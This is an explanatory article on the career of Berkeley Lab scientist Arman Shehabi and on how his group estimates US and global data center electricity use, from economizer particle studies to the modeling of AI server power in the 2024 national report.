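# Arman Shehabi: career and research on data center electricity use

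## Who is Arman Shehabi, and how did he come to study data centers?

Arman Shehabi is a staff scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which the University of California manages for the US Department of Energy. He estimates the electricity use of data centers, facilities that house servers, storage and network equipment along with the power and cooling systems they need. He led the laboratory's national reports on the subject in 2016 and 2024 and co-wrote the June 2026 update.

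Most people see these estimates as a single percentage. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reported the laboratory's updated estimate that data centers could use roughly 11.8 percent of US power by the end of the decade. Utilities and grid operators need such numbers earlier and in more detail to plan supply, and Berkeley Lab (2025) includes support for their load forecasting among the purposes of its data center work. Public records provide little of that detail. Shehabi's webinar slides, *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (2025), noted that information was limited on where data centers are, how large they are and who supplies their electricity. The estimates have also served as a check on alarming claims. For a 2023 talk, *Revisiting Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (University of Chicago, 2023), Shehabi proposed to compare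 often-repeated claims with the laboratory's own research, which had historically shown much slower growth.

### Training and career

Shehabi earned a B.A. from the University of California, San Diego, in 1997, an M.S. from Stanford in 2000 and a Ph.D. in civil and environmental engineering from UC Berkeley in 2009. The title page of Shehabi's dissertation, *Energy Demands and Efficiency Strategies in Data Center Buildings* (2009), lists the degrees.

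Shehabi came to study data centers through an interest in how buildings use energy. In his acknowledgements, he credits Gil Masters, a Stanford professor, with first sparking that interest. Between his two graduate degrees, he worked as an engineering consultant under Charles Eley, and he writes that he repeatedly applied the skills from that job in his doctoral research. According to his Berkeley Lab biography, *Arman Shehabi*, he was also accredited in LEED, the green building rating system, and developed metrics for sustainable buildings.

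At Berkeley his advisors were William Nazaroff and Arpad Horvath. A third committee member, Ashok Gadgil, directed his research at Berkeley Lab, where Shehabi was working well before he had his doctorate. Much of the funding came from Pacific Gas & Electric, the northern California utility, and from the University of California Energy Institute.

Before he joined the laboratory's staff, he held fellowships with the National Academy of Science in Washington and the Consortium on Green Design and Manufacturing at UC Berkeley. An older DatacenterDynamics profile, *Dr. Arman Shehabi*, gives his title as research scientist, but he is now a staff scientist in the Energy Analysis and Environmental Impacts Division, part of the laboratory's Energy Technologies Area. His work there also covers electronic waste, the reuse of building materials and industrial decarbonization. The Org's *Arman Shehabi*,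 an unofficial staff directory entry, lists him as a lecturer at UC Berkeley on climate change mitigation, but his official biography lists no teaching post, so this is unconfirmed.

### The people he works with

A group produced the national estimates. Shehabi (2024) named the colleagues who worked on the laboratory's modeling in *The evolution of data center energy use*, his slides for a National Academies workshop. Several of them had been doing this work longer than he had.

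Jonathan Koomey produced the early server estimates. He compiled the power draw of the most popular server models in each price class and found that servers' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide. Eric Masanet worked on equipment-based modeling, which starts from a count of machines. He is now a professor at UC Santa Barbara and a faculty scientist at Berkeley Lab, according to Carnegie Mellon University's page *Eric Masanet*. His doctorate, in mechanical engineering, is also from Berkeley.

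Sarah Smith is the first author of the 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Her Berkeley doctorate was on turning organic waste into energy. Berkeley Lab's *Sarah Smith* lists staff awards for her work on both earlier reports, including one for leading the 2024 report to completion. Dale Sartor, a licensed mechanical engineer who has since retired, oversaw the laboratory's center of expertise on data center efficiency. In his dissertation, Shehabi thanks Sartor for help with the data center work. Alex Newkirk is part of the more recent modeling team and co-wrote the update with Smith, Sartor and others.

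### Why operators kept outside air out

Servers turn the electricity they consume into heat, which must be removed. Shehabi cites measurements from 22 California data centers in which computing equipment used 59% of the electricity, chillers and pumps used 25%, and ventilation used another 10%. An economizer reduces the electricity needed for cooling by using cool outdoor conditions to lighten the load on the chillers. The simplest kind opens dampers in cool weather, blows outside air through the server room, and exhausts the warm air. Ordinary commercial buildings routinely used economizers, and some building codes required them, but most data center operators were unwilling to use them.

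They worried about dust, specifically salt particles. Fine particles settle on circuit boards in the gaps between conductors. If the air becomes humid enough, particles of water-soluble salts such as ammonium sulfate absorb moisture, dissolve and conduct electricity, so current can leak across gaps that should insulate. Earlier laboratory work had shown that high sulfate concentrations at high humidity could make equipment fail, but nobody knew whether the air in a working data center came close to those conditions. Companies did not share their failure records, and by some claims an outage could cost as much as $30 million a minute at peak times. The technical committee of ASHRAE, the heating and cooling engineers' society, declined to recommend for or against outside air until someone had done more research.

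Shehabi divided the problem into two questions: how much particle levels rise with outside air, and how much higher levels shorten the life of the equipment. In his dissertation, he addresses the first and states that he leaves the second open.

In 2006 he took particle counters to eight data centers in northern California, generally for several days to a week at each. One counter sat in the outside air intake and the other in front of a server rack, and both recorded particles between 0.3 and 5 micrometers across. Seven of the sites had conventional cooling. The eighth, in Sunnyvale, had an economizer that switched between about 1% and 85% outside air depending on the outdoor temperature.

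The air in the conventional rooms was clean, with average particle concentrations below 1 microgram per cubic meter, except in a second round of monitoring at Dublin, where the average was 3.7. At Rocklin and Walnut Creek, two sites he analyzed closely, the concentration in front of the servers was about 1% of the outdoor level. At Sunnyvale, that proportion was about 3% with the dampers nearly shut and 36% with them open, and the indoor concentration rose nearly tenfold. Even so, Sunnyvale's average of 4.6 micrograms was less than a third of ASHRAE's suggested limit of 15 for fine particles.

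To explain the numbers he used a material balance, which sets the particles entering a room against those leaving it:

indoor ÷ outdoor concentration = S(1 − f) ÷ (S + D + rR)

Here S is the flow of outside air and R the flow of recirculated air, each divided by the volume of the room. The fractions f and r are the shares of particles that the filters remove from those two flows, and D is the rate at which particles settle on surfaces. Conventional rooms stay clean because the same air passes through the filters again and again. At Rocklin, fans recirculated 5,607 cubic meters of air a minute and brought in only 9 from outside. Even ignoring settling, filters that caught just one particle in ten would keep the indoor particle level at about 1.4% of the outdoor level. With Sunnyvale's dampers open, the same filters would leave the indoor level at about 88% of the outdoor level, because most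 of the air passes through them only once.

Real filters catch large particles better than small ones, which is why the measured figure at Sunnyvale was only 36%. Sulfate, the material operators had most reason to fear, is mostly in small particles. Shehabi's model gave 88% for sulfate alone with the dampers open, so total particle mass understates exposure to it.

### Testing better filters

If the trouble is that air passes through the filter only once, a better filter is the obvious remedy. Shehabi returned to Sunnyvale in August 2008 to test this. He kept the economizer off from noon to 6 p.m. and on for the rest of the day. The industry grades filters by MERV number, and filters with higher numbers remove more particles. Shehabi compared MERV 7, the normal grade in data centers, with MERV 11 and MERV 14, using each for about a week.

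No one knew what level of particles was safe, so he set a strict target and asked whether a data center with an economizer could keep its air as clean as the air in a data center without one. If it could, operators would be taking no new risk. The table gives the indoor particle concentration as a percentage of the outdoor concentration.

| Particles | MERV 7, economizer off | MERV 7, economizer on | MERV 14, economizer on |
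|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (optical counter) | 8 | 24 | 7 |
| Sulfate | 38 | 77 | 39 |
| Black carbon (soot, filter samples) | 57 | 95 | 50 |
| Nitrate | 9 | 45 | 19 |
| Chloride | 67 | 31 | 26 |

For fine particles, sulfate and soot, the better filter returned the proportion to about its level with the economizer off. The proportion for nitrate fell by more than half but was still twice the conventional level. The filters barely reduced chloride, which Shehabi thought needed further investigation because so many data centers are near a coast. The proportions are more reliable here than the raw concentrations because the outdoor air happened to be much cleaner while the MERV 14 filters were in. All these measurements come from one building beside a freeway during one summer month.

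A denser filter also makes the fans use more electricity, which might have cancelled out the saving. Shehabi compared the two. He used meter readings to estimate the saving, subtracting the computers' power from the whole building's and comparing the remainder with the economizer on and off. Some of that difference came from the cooler night, so he subtracted 35 kilowatts, the gap he had found over two days when the economizer never ran. That left average savings of 107 kilowatts with MERV 7 filters, 84 with MERV 11 and 108 with MERV 14. He calculated the fan power from the fans' design curves and the filter manufacturer's resistance figures. It rose from 64 kilowatts with MERV 7 to 67 with MERV 11 and 70 with MERV 14.

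The best filter increased power use by about 6 kilowatts around the clock, or roughly 144 kilowatt-hours a day. The economizer saved about 108 kilowatts for 18 hours a day, or roughly 1,940 kilowatt-hours. August was also an unfavorable month for the test, because the chillers could seldom shut down completely.

Shehabi also co-wrote a report to Pacific Gas & Electric on the same tests, and its results look less favorable to the better filters. In *Impact of Air Filtration on the Energy and Indoor Air Quality*, Ganguly, Shehabi and colleagues (2009) put the saving in heating, ventilation and air-conditioning energy at 56% with standard filters and 38% with improved ones. Weather probably accounts for much of the gap. The improved filters included both MERV 11 and MERV 14, and the MERV 11 week was the hottest of the three, averaging 21.2°C outdoors while the economizer ran, compared with 18.0°C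 for MERV 7. They calculated that the economizer with standard filters would pay for itself in seven months.

### Outside air or cold water

Operators who still distrusted outside air could use a water-side economizer, which keeps the room sealed and uses the cooling towers to chill the air conditioners' water. The chillers then don't have to run in cool weather, and no extra particles come in. A water-side economizer needs more equipment and maintenance than an air-side one. *Energy Implications of Economizer Use in California Data Centers* (2008), the conference paper behind the dissertation's fourth chapter, compares the two.

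The comparison is a computer simulation of the same imaginary data center, with 2,800 square meters of floor and 2 megawatts of computing load, in each of five California cities over a typical year of hourly weather. Shehabi expressed the results as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead, and a PUE of 2.0 means cooling, lighting and power losses use as much energy as the computers.

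Without an economizer, the PUE was 1.55 in every city. Air-side economizers lowered it to between 1.42, in San Francisco, and 1.46, in Fresno and Los Angeles. Water-side economizers lowered it only to 1.53 or 1.54. In San Jose, the drop from 1.55 to 1.44 saved about 1.9 million kilowatt-hours a year, or more than $130,000 at seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

The settings mattered a great deal in San Francisco, even though its cool climate should have suited both designs. The damp air kept the cooling towers slightly too warm for the chillers to switch off. The moisture also often raised the load enough to start a second chiller, and both chillers then ran inefficiently.

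Humidity was also a problem for air-side economizers. The savings above are for data centers with no humidity limits. When Shehabi imposed the range that ASHRAE then recommended, 40 to 55% relative humidity, the energy used to dry and humidify the incoming air cancelled the savings, and in most of the cities the economizer design used more electricity than the conventional one. Better sensors could avoid some of that waste, but few operators had them. In his view, the evidence that servers needed such tight limits was poor.

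### A first national estimate

The last research chapter moves from one imaginary building to the whole country and depends on work the laboratory had already done for Congress. At the end of 2006, in Public Law 109-431, Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency to study data center energy use. Berkeley Lab researchers under Richard Brown did much of the analysis. Shehabi, then a doctoral student, co-wrote the 2007 report to Congress, as did Masanet, Koomey and Sartor. They found that US data centers had doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2006, to about 60 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. They projected that the total would pass 100 TWh in 2011 if growth continued at a similar rate.

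For that report the group built a bottom-up model, an estimate that counts equipment, multiplies by the power each unit draws, and adds cooling and other overhead. Shehabi brought the equipment counts forward to 2008 and reworked the overhead. His calculation of the computing part is:

computing energy = [Σ(N ÷ V × E) + H × e × (1 + a)] × (1 + n)

N is the number of servers of a given class in a given kind of space. It comes from sales tracking by IDC, a market research firm that sorts servers into three price classes. E is the electricity one such server uses in a year. For the cheapest class, which IDC calls volume servers, Shehabi started from an average draw of 235 watts, or about 2,060 kilowatt-hours a year if run constantly. High-end servers, costing more than $500,000 each, drew 9,292 watts.

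V allows for virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several. Volume servers typically ran at 5 to 15% of their capacity while drawing 60 to 90% of their maximum power, so merging them could save a great deal of electricity. E also falls if a server slows its processor when there is little to do, which by Shehabi's figures cut the power draw of a lightly loaded volume server from 235 watts to about 188. The formula then adds storage, calculated as the number of disk drives H times the yearly electricity use of each drive e, with an allowance a for the equipment around them. Network equipment is added as a fraction n of everything else.

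Shehabi drew on his own research to estimate the overhead. He modeled a separate PUE for each climate and each of five kinds of space, from closets with one or two servers to halls with thousands. A simpler method would have been to multiply the computing energy by one national PUE, which most people then put at about 2. Separating the kinds of space mattered because 37% of volume servers were in closets and small server rooms, where efficient cooling was least likely.

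The result for 2008 was 62 to 70 TWh. This is somewhat below the roughly 74 TWh implied by the 2007 report, assuming steady growth from 60 TWh in 2006 to 100 TWh in 2011. The difference doesn't prove that growth was already slowing, because it is small and the two methods treated cooling too differently.

Shehabi estimated that efficient computing equipment and cooling could save about 65 to 70% of the total, or 40 to 50 TWh a year. This was the technical potential if operators adopted the measures throughout the industry, and he did not predict that they would.

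## Why did his earlier studies find that electricity use had stopped growing?

From about 2010 to 2016, US data centers did more computing every year on nearly the same amount of electricity. Shehabi and his colleagues described this in a national report in 2016 and in papers in 2018 and 2020. Electricity use began to climb again in 2017, so their explanation applies only to the earlier period.

### The 2016 national report

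The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) used the bottom-up model from the 2007 report to Congress, but with finer equipment categories. The group classed servers by price and number of processors, and counted hard disks, solid-state drives and four speeds of network port separately. They then divided the equipment among eleven kinds of space, from closets to hyperscale data centers, the warehouse-sized facilities that developed alongside cloud computing and social media.

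They also separated servers sold by brands such as Dell from "unbranded" servers, which large internet companies buy directly from the manufacturer. Koomey's 2011 study had largely missed the unbranded ones because IDC did not yet track them explicitly. Without them, the number of servers in the country would have seemed to level off and then shrink slightly after 2007.

The group estimated that data centers used about 70 TWh in 2014, or 1.8% of US electricity. Their use had nearly doubled in the early 2000s, but it grew by 24% from 2005 to 2010 and by only about 4% from 2010 to 2014. Most conspicuously, growth in server shipments fell from 15% a year in the early 2000s to 5%, and then to 3% after 2010. The recession probably explains a sharp drop in shipments in 2009, but growth stayed slow afterwards, and nearly all of it went to hyperscale data centers.

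The main projection, "Current Trends", extended this pattern and put electricity use at 73 TWh in 2020. It used IDC's shipment forecasts from late 2014. It also required the share of servers in hyperscale data centers. Nobody had published that figure, so the group assumed a straight-line rise from zero in 2005 to 40% in 2020.

Other scenarios showed what more determined efforts could save.

| Scenario | What changes | Saving in 2020 against Current Trends |
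|---|---|---|
| Improved Management | Operators remove unused servers and manage airflow better in smaller data centers | 10% |
| Hyperscale Shift | Most servers in smaller data centers move to hyperscale ones | 25% |
| Improved Management and Hyperscale Shift | Both of the above | 30% |
| Best Practices | Operators also merge workloads onto fewer servers and adopt the most efficient equipment and cooling | 40% |
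| Best Practices and Hyperscale Shift | Both of the above | About 45% |

The last of these would have cut electricity use in 2020 to about 40 TWh. In the Best Practices scenario, more than half of the savings came from cooling and other overhead, partly because servers that draw less power also need less cooling.

### How computing grew without more electricity

A server that is doing nothing still draws a lot of power. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Data center growth in the United States*, set out the mathematics of the model, and for an ordinary server it comes down to this:

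average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

In 2010 a typical server with two processors drew 365 watts at full load and 216 watts when idle. The group assumed that servers in companies' own data centers ran at 10% utilization. At that level the server drew about 231 watts, or 63% of its maximum power, while doing a tenth of the work it could do.

Suppose a company has two such servers, which together draw 462 watts, and moves both workloads onto one. The remaining server runs at 25% utilization, with 10% for each workload and 5% for the virtualization software. It draws about 253 watts, so the same work takes 45% less power.

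Cooling widens the gap. The group estimated a PUE of 2.60 for a small server room in 2010 and 1.25 for a hyperscale data center. With overhead included, the two servers in the server room use about 1,200 watts, while the single server in a hyperscale data center uses about 317.

Newer equipment also helped. The group expected idle power to fall from 216 to 149 watts by 2020, which would lower the merged server's power from 253 watts to 203. Better chips let a server do more computing at the same wattage, and in test data maximum power stayed roughly constant from 2007 to 2015. The group also projected that average hard disk capacity would grow from 0.9 to 10 terabytes over the decade while power per disk fell from 11.3 to 6.5 watts.

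Some of these inputs had better evidence than others. Sales records provided a count of servers, and test results supported the figures for maximum power. The group had little data on how busy servers were, so they assumed an average utilization for each kind of space that rose by about five percentage points over the decade. For idle power, they drew one trend for the best servers and another for the worst, then assumed that the average was nine-tenths of the way from the best to the worst.

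To estimate the effect of efficiency, Shehabi's group ran the model again with utilization, idle power, disk and network power, and PUE held at 2010 levels, while still letting chips improve. Electricity use came out 60% higher in 2014 and 170% higher in 2020. When the report appeared, Berkeley Lab (2016) quoted Shehabi as putting the decade's savings at "about 620 billion kilowatt-hours, or more than $60 billion". Only 100 of those 620 TWh were saved in 2010–2014, and the other 520 TWh were a forecast. The same comparison in the 2018 paper gave a total of about 475 TWh, so the estimate depended heavily on how the group modeled electricity use without the efficiency gains.

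### Measuring the work as well as the electricity

Flat electricity use shows greater efficiency only if the amount of work is growing, and the number of servers is a poor guide to that. The 2018 paper therefore proposed a measure called the full processor equivalent, which multiplies the number of processors by their average utilization. By this measure, 150 single-processor servers running at 10% count as 15.

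In their model, the number of volume servers, by far the most common class, nearly doubled from 4.1 million in 2010 to 7.9 million in 2017, while electricity use stayed near 70 TWh. This count ignores processor speed, so it understates the growth in computing. After accounting for faster chips, the group estimated that computing grew roughly tenfold.

Much of the improvement came from moving servers into large, efficient data centers. In 2010 a large data center run by a service provider needed about a seventh as much electricity per full processor equivalent as a small one that a company ran for itself. This also suggested that the flat period might not last, because once most servers are in the most efficient facilities, moving servers saves little more, and a PUE close to 1.0 has almost no room to fall.

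### The global estimate and the case against extrapolation

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to the whole world in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, a paper in *Science*. They disputed widely cited claims that data centers' energy use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. Analysts usually arrived at such claims by taking an older bottom-up estimate and scaling it up in line with something easier to track, such as internet traffic or investment.

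Koomey (2020) summarized the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Data center electricity use rose by 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, or about 1% of the world's electricity. Over the same years, data center traffic rose 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold. Compute instances (virtual machines that run on physical servers) reached 6.5 times their 2010 number, but the number of physical servers rose by only 30%. Electricity use per compute instance therefore fell by about 20% a year.

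Scaling the 2010 total by traffic alone, without accounting for efficiency gains, would give more than 2,000 TWh for 2018, about ten times the group's estimate. Published extrapolations were less crude, but Shehabi said in Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020) that less detailed studies had predicted rapid growth without fully considering the industry's past efficiency gains.

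A reliable total also makes it possible to check other claims. Masanet and Lei tested two in *How much energy do data centers really use?* (2020). The first was the common claim that data centers emit as much carbon dioxide as aviation, or roughly 900 billion kilograms a year. If data centers use 205 TWh a year, as they estimated, each kilowatt-hour would have to produce about 4.4 kilograms, more than four times the figure for an average coal plant. The second was that watching half an hour of Netflix causes as much carbon dioxide as driving almost four miles. That claim assumed that the data centers behind Netflix used about 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times their estimate for all the data centers in the world.

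Estimates based on counting equipment can still disagree. In *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton found two credible global figures for 2020, 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Hintemann, who also worked mainly from hardware data. Masanet's group and Hintemann differed mainly on whether to include cryptocurrency mining and on how much work had moved from old data centers to the cloud.

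The group calculated that known efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of demand for computing, but it did not predict that use would stay flat. Compute instances had been doubling about every three years, so at that pace the measures could have offset growth only until about 2021. Masanet warned that electricity use might rise sharply later in the decade, and he and Lei named AI as a service that might outpace the efficiency gains.

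### How the 2016 report held up

Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) re-examined the years from 2014 with better data in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They confirmed that electricity use had been flat, but at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, rather than the 70 TWh given for 2014 in the earlier report.

Changes to the server figures account for about a third of that difference. New records put shipments a few percent lower. More servers than the group had thought were still in small and company-run data centers, where they did less work and so drew less power each. The group had also made a mistake of the kind they criticized in others. In 2016 they had assumed that the power draw of high-end servers would keep growing until 2020 at its 2000 to 2007 rate, about 7% a year, and reach 20,200 watts per server. Manufacturers never shipped servers like that. High-end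 servers were a tiny part of the installed base, but the assumed wattage was large enough to raise the estimated total noticeably. Speaking about forecasting errors, Masanet told UC Santa Barbara, "We've encountered these pitfalls in our own work."

The rest of the difference is in the overhead, where the new figure is not clearly better. Some of the reduction occurs because servers that use less electricity need less cooling. But the group also adopted a lower average PUE, partly because their new model assumes that cooling systems run as designed. If many systems run worse than that, the true figure for 2014 is above 60 TWh. Another reason they gave, that fewer servers had moved to hyperscale data centers, is hard to follow. Those facilities have the lowest PUE, so having fewer servers in them should raise the average.

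The projection did much worse than the estimate. In his 2024 workshop slides, Shehabi asked whether the doubling in one old report would continue to 2011 and whether the flat line in the other would continue to 2020. Neither trend continued. By the newer figures, electricity use rose from about 60 TWh in 2016 to 76 TWh in 2018, more than a quarter in two years, whereas the 2016 report had projected 4% growth over six years. From 2018 to 2020, actual use was above every scenario in that report except the one with frozen efficiency, which was never meant as a forecast. Because the report's starting point was too high, the gap between the projected and actual totals understates the error in growth.

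The group's explanation is that its scenarios missed the rise of AI. Accelerated servers, which contain graphics processors (GPUs) or other specialized chips, used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. This increase explains much of the later growth in electricity use, but it can hardly explain most of the 16 TWh rise by 2018. The total number of servers also began to grow in 2017, and conventional servers' electricity use rose from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023. The 2016 report therefore also underestimated demand for ordinary computing.

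The full formula in the 2018 paper includes a factor for GPUs, but the group set it to have no effect through 2020 because only about 5% of the servers shipped worldwide in 2016 contained any, and there was little data on how quickly that would change. They kept the factor in the model as a reminder to check GPU use again.

Shehabi and his colleagues had also warned, in the last pages of the 2016 report, that the flat period might be "simply a plateau before an increase in electricity demand". They worried that the savings from fuller servers, lower idle power and better cooling would reach their limits. Growth instead returned while efficiency was still improving. Cooling and other overhead fell from 40% of data center electricity in 2014 to 30% in 2023, while total use nearly tripled.

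## How does the 2024 report estimate the electricity used by AI?

Congress ordered the 2024 report in the Energy Act of 2020, without mentioning AI in the request. It gave the Department of Energy until December 27, 2024, to update the 2016 report. The update had to compare the old projections with data for 2015 to 2019, analyze cloud computing, mobile devices, social media and big data, evaluate water use, and make new projections through fiscal year 2025. PolicyRisk's *Energy Efficiency for Data Center Buildings* reprints this section of the act. Shehabi and colleagues published the report on December 19, 2024, and extended the projections to 2028. By then the main uncertainty was how many AI servers there would be and how heavily they would be used.

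Shehabi led a team of ten that included Smith, Newkirk, Koomey, Masanet and Sartor. Experts from about 50 organizations, mostly equipment manufacturers and companies that own or use data centers, answered the team's questions and commented on drafts. These experts knew how the equipment runs, but they came from the industry under study, and very few companies publish electricity figures that could confirm what they said.

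### Why the group counted servers

Shehabi and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on the many other forecasts available in 2024. Utilities have consistently overestimated both peak and average demand. Some also count projects that may never connect to their grid. For example, Microsoft complained that Georgia Power was including data centers whose operators had not yet chosen it as their supplier. Many financial firms keep the models behind their forecasts private. Forecasts that extrapolate from a starting figure multiply any error in that figure.

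Counting equipment also shows where growth comes from. In Berkeley Lab's announcement of the report, Shehabi said that knowing "what's causing the growth in energy use" helps people look for efficiencies.

The method can also give high estimates. Boston Consulting Group had suggested that data centers could use 7.5% of US electricity by 2030, while the upper end of the 2024 report's range is 12.0% in 2028. The method works only for the near future. In his 2025 webinar slides, Shehabi noted that a forecast for the next three or four years can draw on chip orders and construction already under way, but he called longer forecasts "anyone's guess".

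### From shipments to servers in use

The first step is to estimate the installed base, the number of servers in operation. Smith and colleagues restate the 2024 calculation in an appendix to their update:

servers this year = servers last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

The number of servers retired each year equals the number shipped L years earlier, where L is the assumed lifetime of a server. The group used 4.4 years up to 2019, 5 years in 2020 and 5.7 years by 2023, because operators were keeping their machines longer. A longer lifetime raises the estimate of servers in use. If companies bought 6 million servers every year, about 26 million would be in use with a lifetime of 4.4 years and about 34 million with a lifetime of 5.7 years.

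The shipment figures come from IDC. US shipments were between 2.8 and 3.4 million servers a year from the mid-2000s to 2016, then passed 6.5 million in 2022. Using these figures, the report estimates that the installed base grew from 14 million servers in 2014 to 21 million at the end of 2020, of which 1.6 million were AI servers.

The group had to estimate the number of AI servers from the number of GPUs. IDC estimated that US data centers received half a million or fewer GPUs a year from 2017 to 2019, and that the number rose rapidly from 2021. Omdia, another market research firm, estimated how many servers held two, four or eight GPUs. The group assumed that all the most advanced GPUs went into eight-GPU servers, so it would count 800,000 of those chips as 100,000 servers.

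IDC and Omdia sell these data, so outsiders cannot rerun the calculation without buying them. The firms also revise their estimates. IDC's 2024 forecast of GPU shipments was well above its forecast from a year earlier.

### What one AI server uses

The next step is the average power of each kind of server. Manufacturers publish a rated power, which adds up the maximum draw of every component as if all of them peaked at once. Real servers rarely if ever reach it. The group therefore treated an AI server as being either at work or idle:

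average power = operational power × operational time + idle power × idle time

Operational power is what a server draws during typical work, and operational time and idle time are fractions of the year. For AI servers, the group set operational power at 70% of rated power and idle power at 20%. It assumed an operational time of 80% for training, which builds a model from data and keeps a server busy for long stretches, and 40% for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users.

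Take a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, rated at 10.2 kilowatts. It draws 7.14 kilowatts at work and 2.04 when idle. Used for training, it averages:

7.14 × 0.8 + 2.04 × 0.2 = 6.12 kilowatts

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the training server uses about 53.6 megawatt-hours before cooling. Multiplying its rated power by the same hours would give 89.4 megawatt-hours, two-thirds more. A server used for inference averages 4.08 kilowatts, or about 35.7 megawatt-hours a year. It works half as many hours as the training server but uses two-thirds as much electricity, because it still draws power when idle.

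The last step is to add cooling and other overhead. Using the 2024 method, Smith and colleagues put the average PUE of facilities for AI equipment at 1.145 in 2024, which would bring the training server's electricity use to about 61.4 megawatt-hours.

### Measuring an H100 server

The power percentages are based on measurements. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) tested one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They measured the power used by the whole server, including its processors, memory and fans, while it trained an image classifier and a model that answered questions about pictures using Meta's language model Llama 2. To find an upper limit, they also ran a stress test that kept the GPUs, processors and memory as busy as possible.

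| What the server was doing | Median power (kW) | Share of rated power | Average GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% | – |
| Training the image classifier, 512 images at a time | 4.68 | 46% | 36% |
| Training the image classifier, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 | 61% | 77% |
| Training the language model | 7.92 | 78% | 93% |
| Stress test | 8.43 | 83% | 100% |

The highest reading in any test was 8.48 kilowatts. Six servers at that level would draw about 51 kilowatts, the same as five at their rated power. Brookhaven had designed its racks for five servers, and Latif and colleagues suggest that each rack could take a sixth server.

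With small batches, the server running the image classifier drew less power but used more energy, 123 kilowatt-hours instead of 30, because the job took more than 26 hours instead of about 5. The GPUs spent much of that time waiting for data. A server's average power therefore depends partly on how well its users set up the job.

That is roughly why Shehabi's group chose 70% rather than the 78% measured for the language model. Commercial servers run a mixture of jobs, some of which leave part of the hardware idle. The choice is reasonable, but it is a judgment, because nobody had measured the mixture.

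Measurements from one server are also weak evidence for a cluster of thousands. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, including Shehabi and Koomey, extended the work in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025). They combined the Brookhaven data with power readings that the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud had submitted to an industry benchmark. The combined data contained 116,646 readings from nine training runs on 1, 8 or 64 servers. The researchers gave each run equal weight so that the long ones would not dominate.

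They then fitted a formula that predicts a server's average power from the amount of arithmetic it does:

average power = idle power + β × log(x) ÷ (α + log(x))

Here x is the number of arithmetic operations each server performs in one training step, and α sets how quickly power rises with x. As x grows, power levels off at a ceiling set by β. They fixed idle power at the Brookhaven figure of 1.86 kilowatts and estimated β as 6.89 kilowatts for language models and 6.28 kilowatts for image models. They left the small-batch image run out of the final fit because memory, not computing, limited it.

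The formula's estimates of energy use were off by about 11% on average for the runs in the sample. Two common shortcuts had larger average errors: 37% for multiplying the hours by the whole server's rated power, and 27% for counting only the GPUs' rated power. On four runs that the researchers had kept out of the fit, the formula's error was 5.4%. The researchers think those runs were easier to predict because they kept the hardware busier, and four runs are too few to expect 5.4% in general.

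Under the formula, a cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days would use about 49 gigawatt-hours, compared with 68 if every server drew its rated power. Utilities face this gap between rated and actual power whenever a developer asks for a connection. A grid planner told Newkirk and colleagues that when a company describes a facility as 100 megawatts, the question is "how much demand is that really?"

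The evidence is still limited. The multi-server runs used in the fit all lasted less than an hour, while the largest commercial models train on tens of thousands of GPUs. All the tests measured training, not how much power a server draws during inference.

They also can't show how many hours a year a server works. Smith and colleagues later wrote that the 80% and 40% figures came from conversations with industry experts, with little or no measured data to check them, and they have since lowered the figure for inference. That figure was always the less certain of the two, because inference depends on how many people use AI and when, and companies choose among several kinds of chip for it. Shehabi and colleagues thought inference could eventually use far more electricity than training, because a company that has paid to train a model wants to spread the cost over as many customers as possible.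 They estimated that inference already accounted for nearly 60% of the electricity used by AI servers in 2023.

### The national total

To get from single servers to the country, the group repeated the calculation for each kind of equipment and data center:

annual electricity = Σ(number of devices × average power × 8,760 hours) × PUE

The group also had to estimate the power draw of conventional servers. Industry analysts told them that a typical new two-processor server reached 1,000 watts or more at full load, while two public test databases suggested about 750 and 600 watts. The group chose 600 because servers in that database averaged about 50 cores per processor, compared with about 150 in the other, and IDC's sales data showed that most buyers were getting closer to 50.

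The group simulated nine kinds of cooling system using weather data from 965 stations around the country. The average PUE fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023.

After staying flat at about 60 TWh for years, total data center electricity use reached 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024) gives the unrounded 2014 figure as 58 TWh. Growth averaged about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Accelerated servers and their cooling accounted for roughly a quarter of the 2023 total.

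These totals leave out cryptocurrency mining. Miners use specialized machines that do not appear in the server shipment data, so the group estimated their electricity use separately, from the computing rate of the Bitcoin network. For comparison, the US Energy Information Administration estimated that mining used about 70 TWh in 2023.

### What sets the range for 2028

For 2028 the group gave a range of 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7 to 12.0% of forecast US electricity use. They varied four things:

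- **GPU shipments:** the low end uses IDC's 2023 forecast and the high end its 2024 forecast. This gives about 8 million AI servers at one end and 12 million at the other.
- **Operational power:** 60 to 80% of rated power.
- **Operational time:** 75 to 85% for training and 37.5 to 42.5% for inference.
- **Cooling and other overhead:** PUE values 10% lower or higher, which gives a national average of 1.15 to 1.35.

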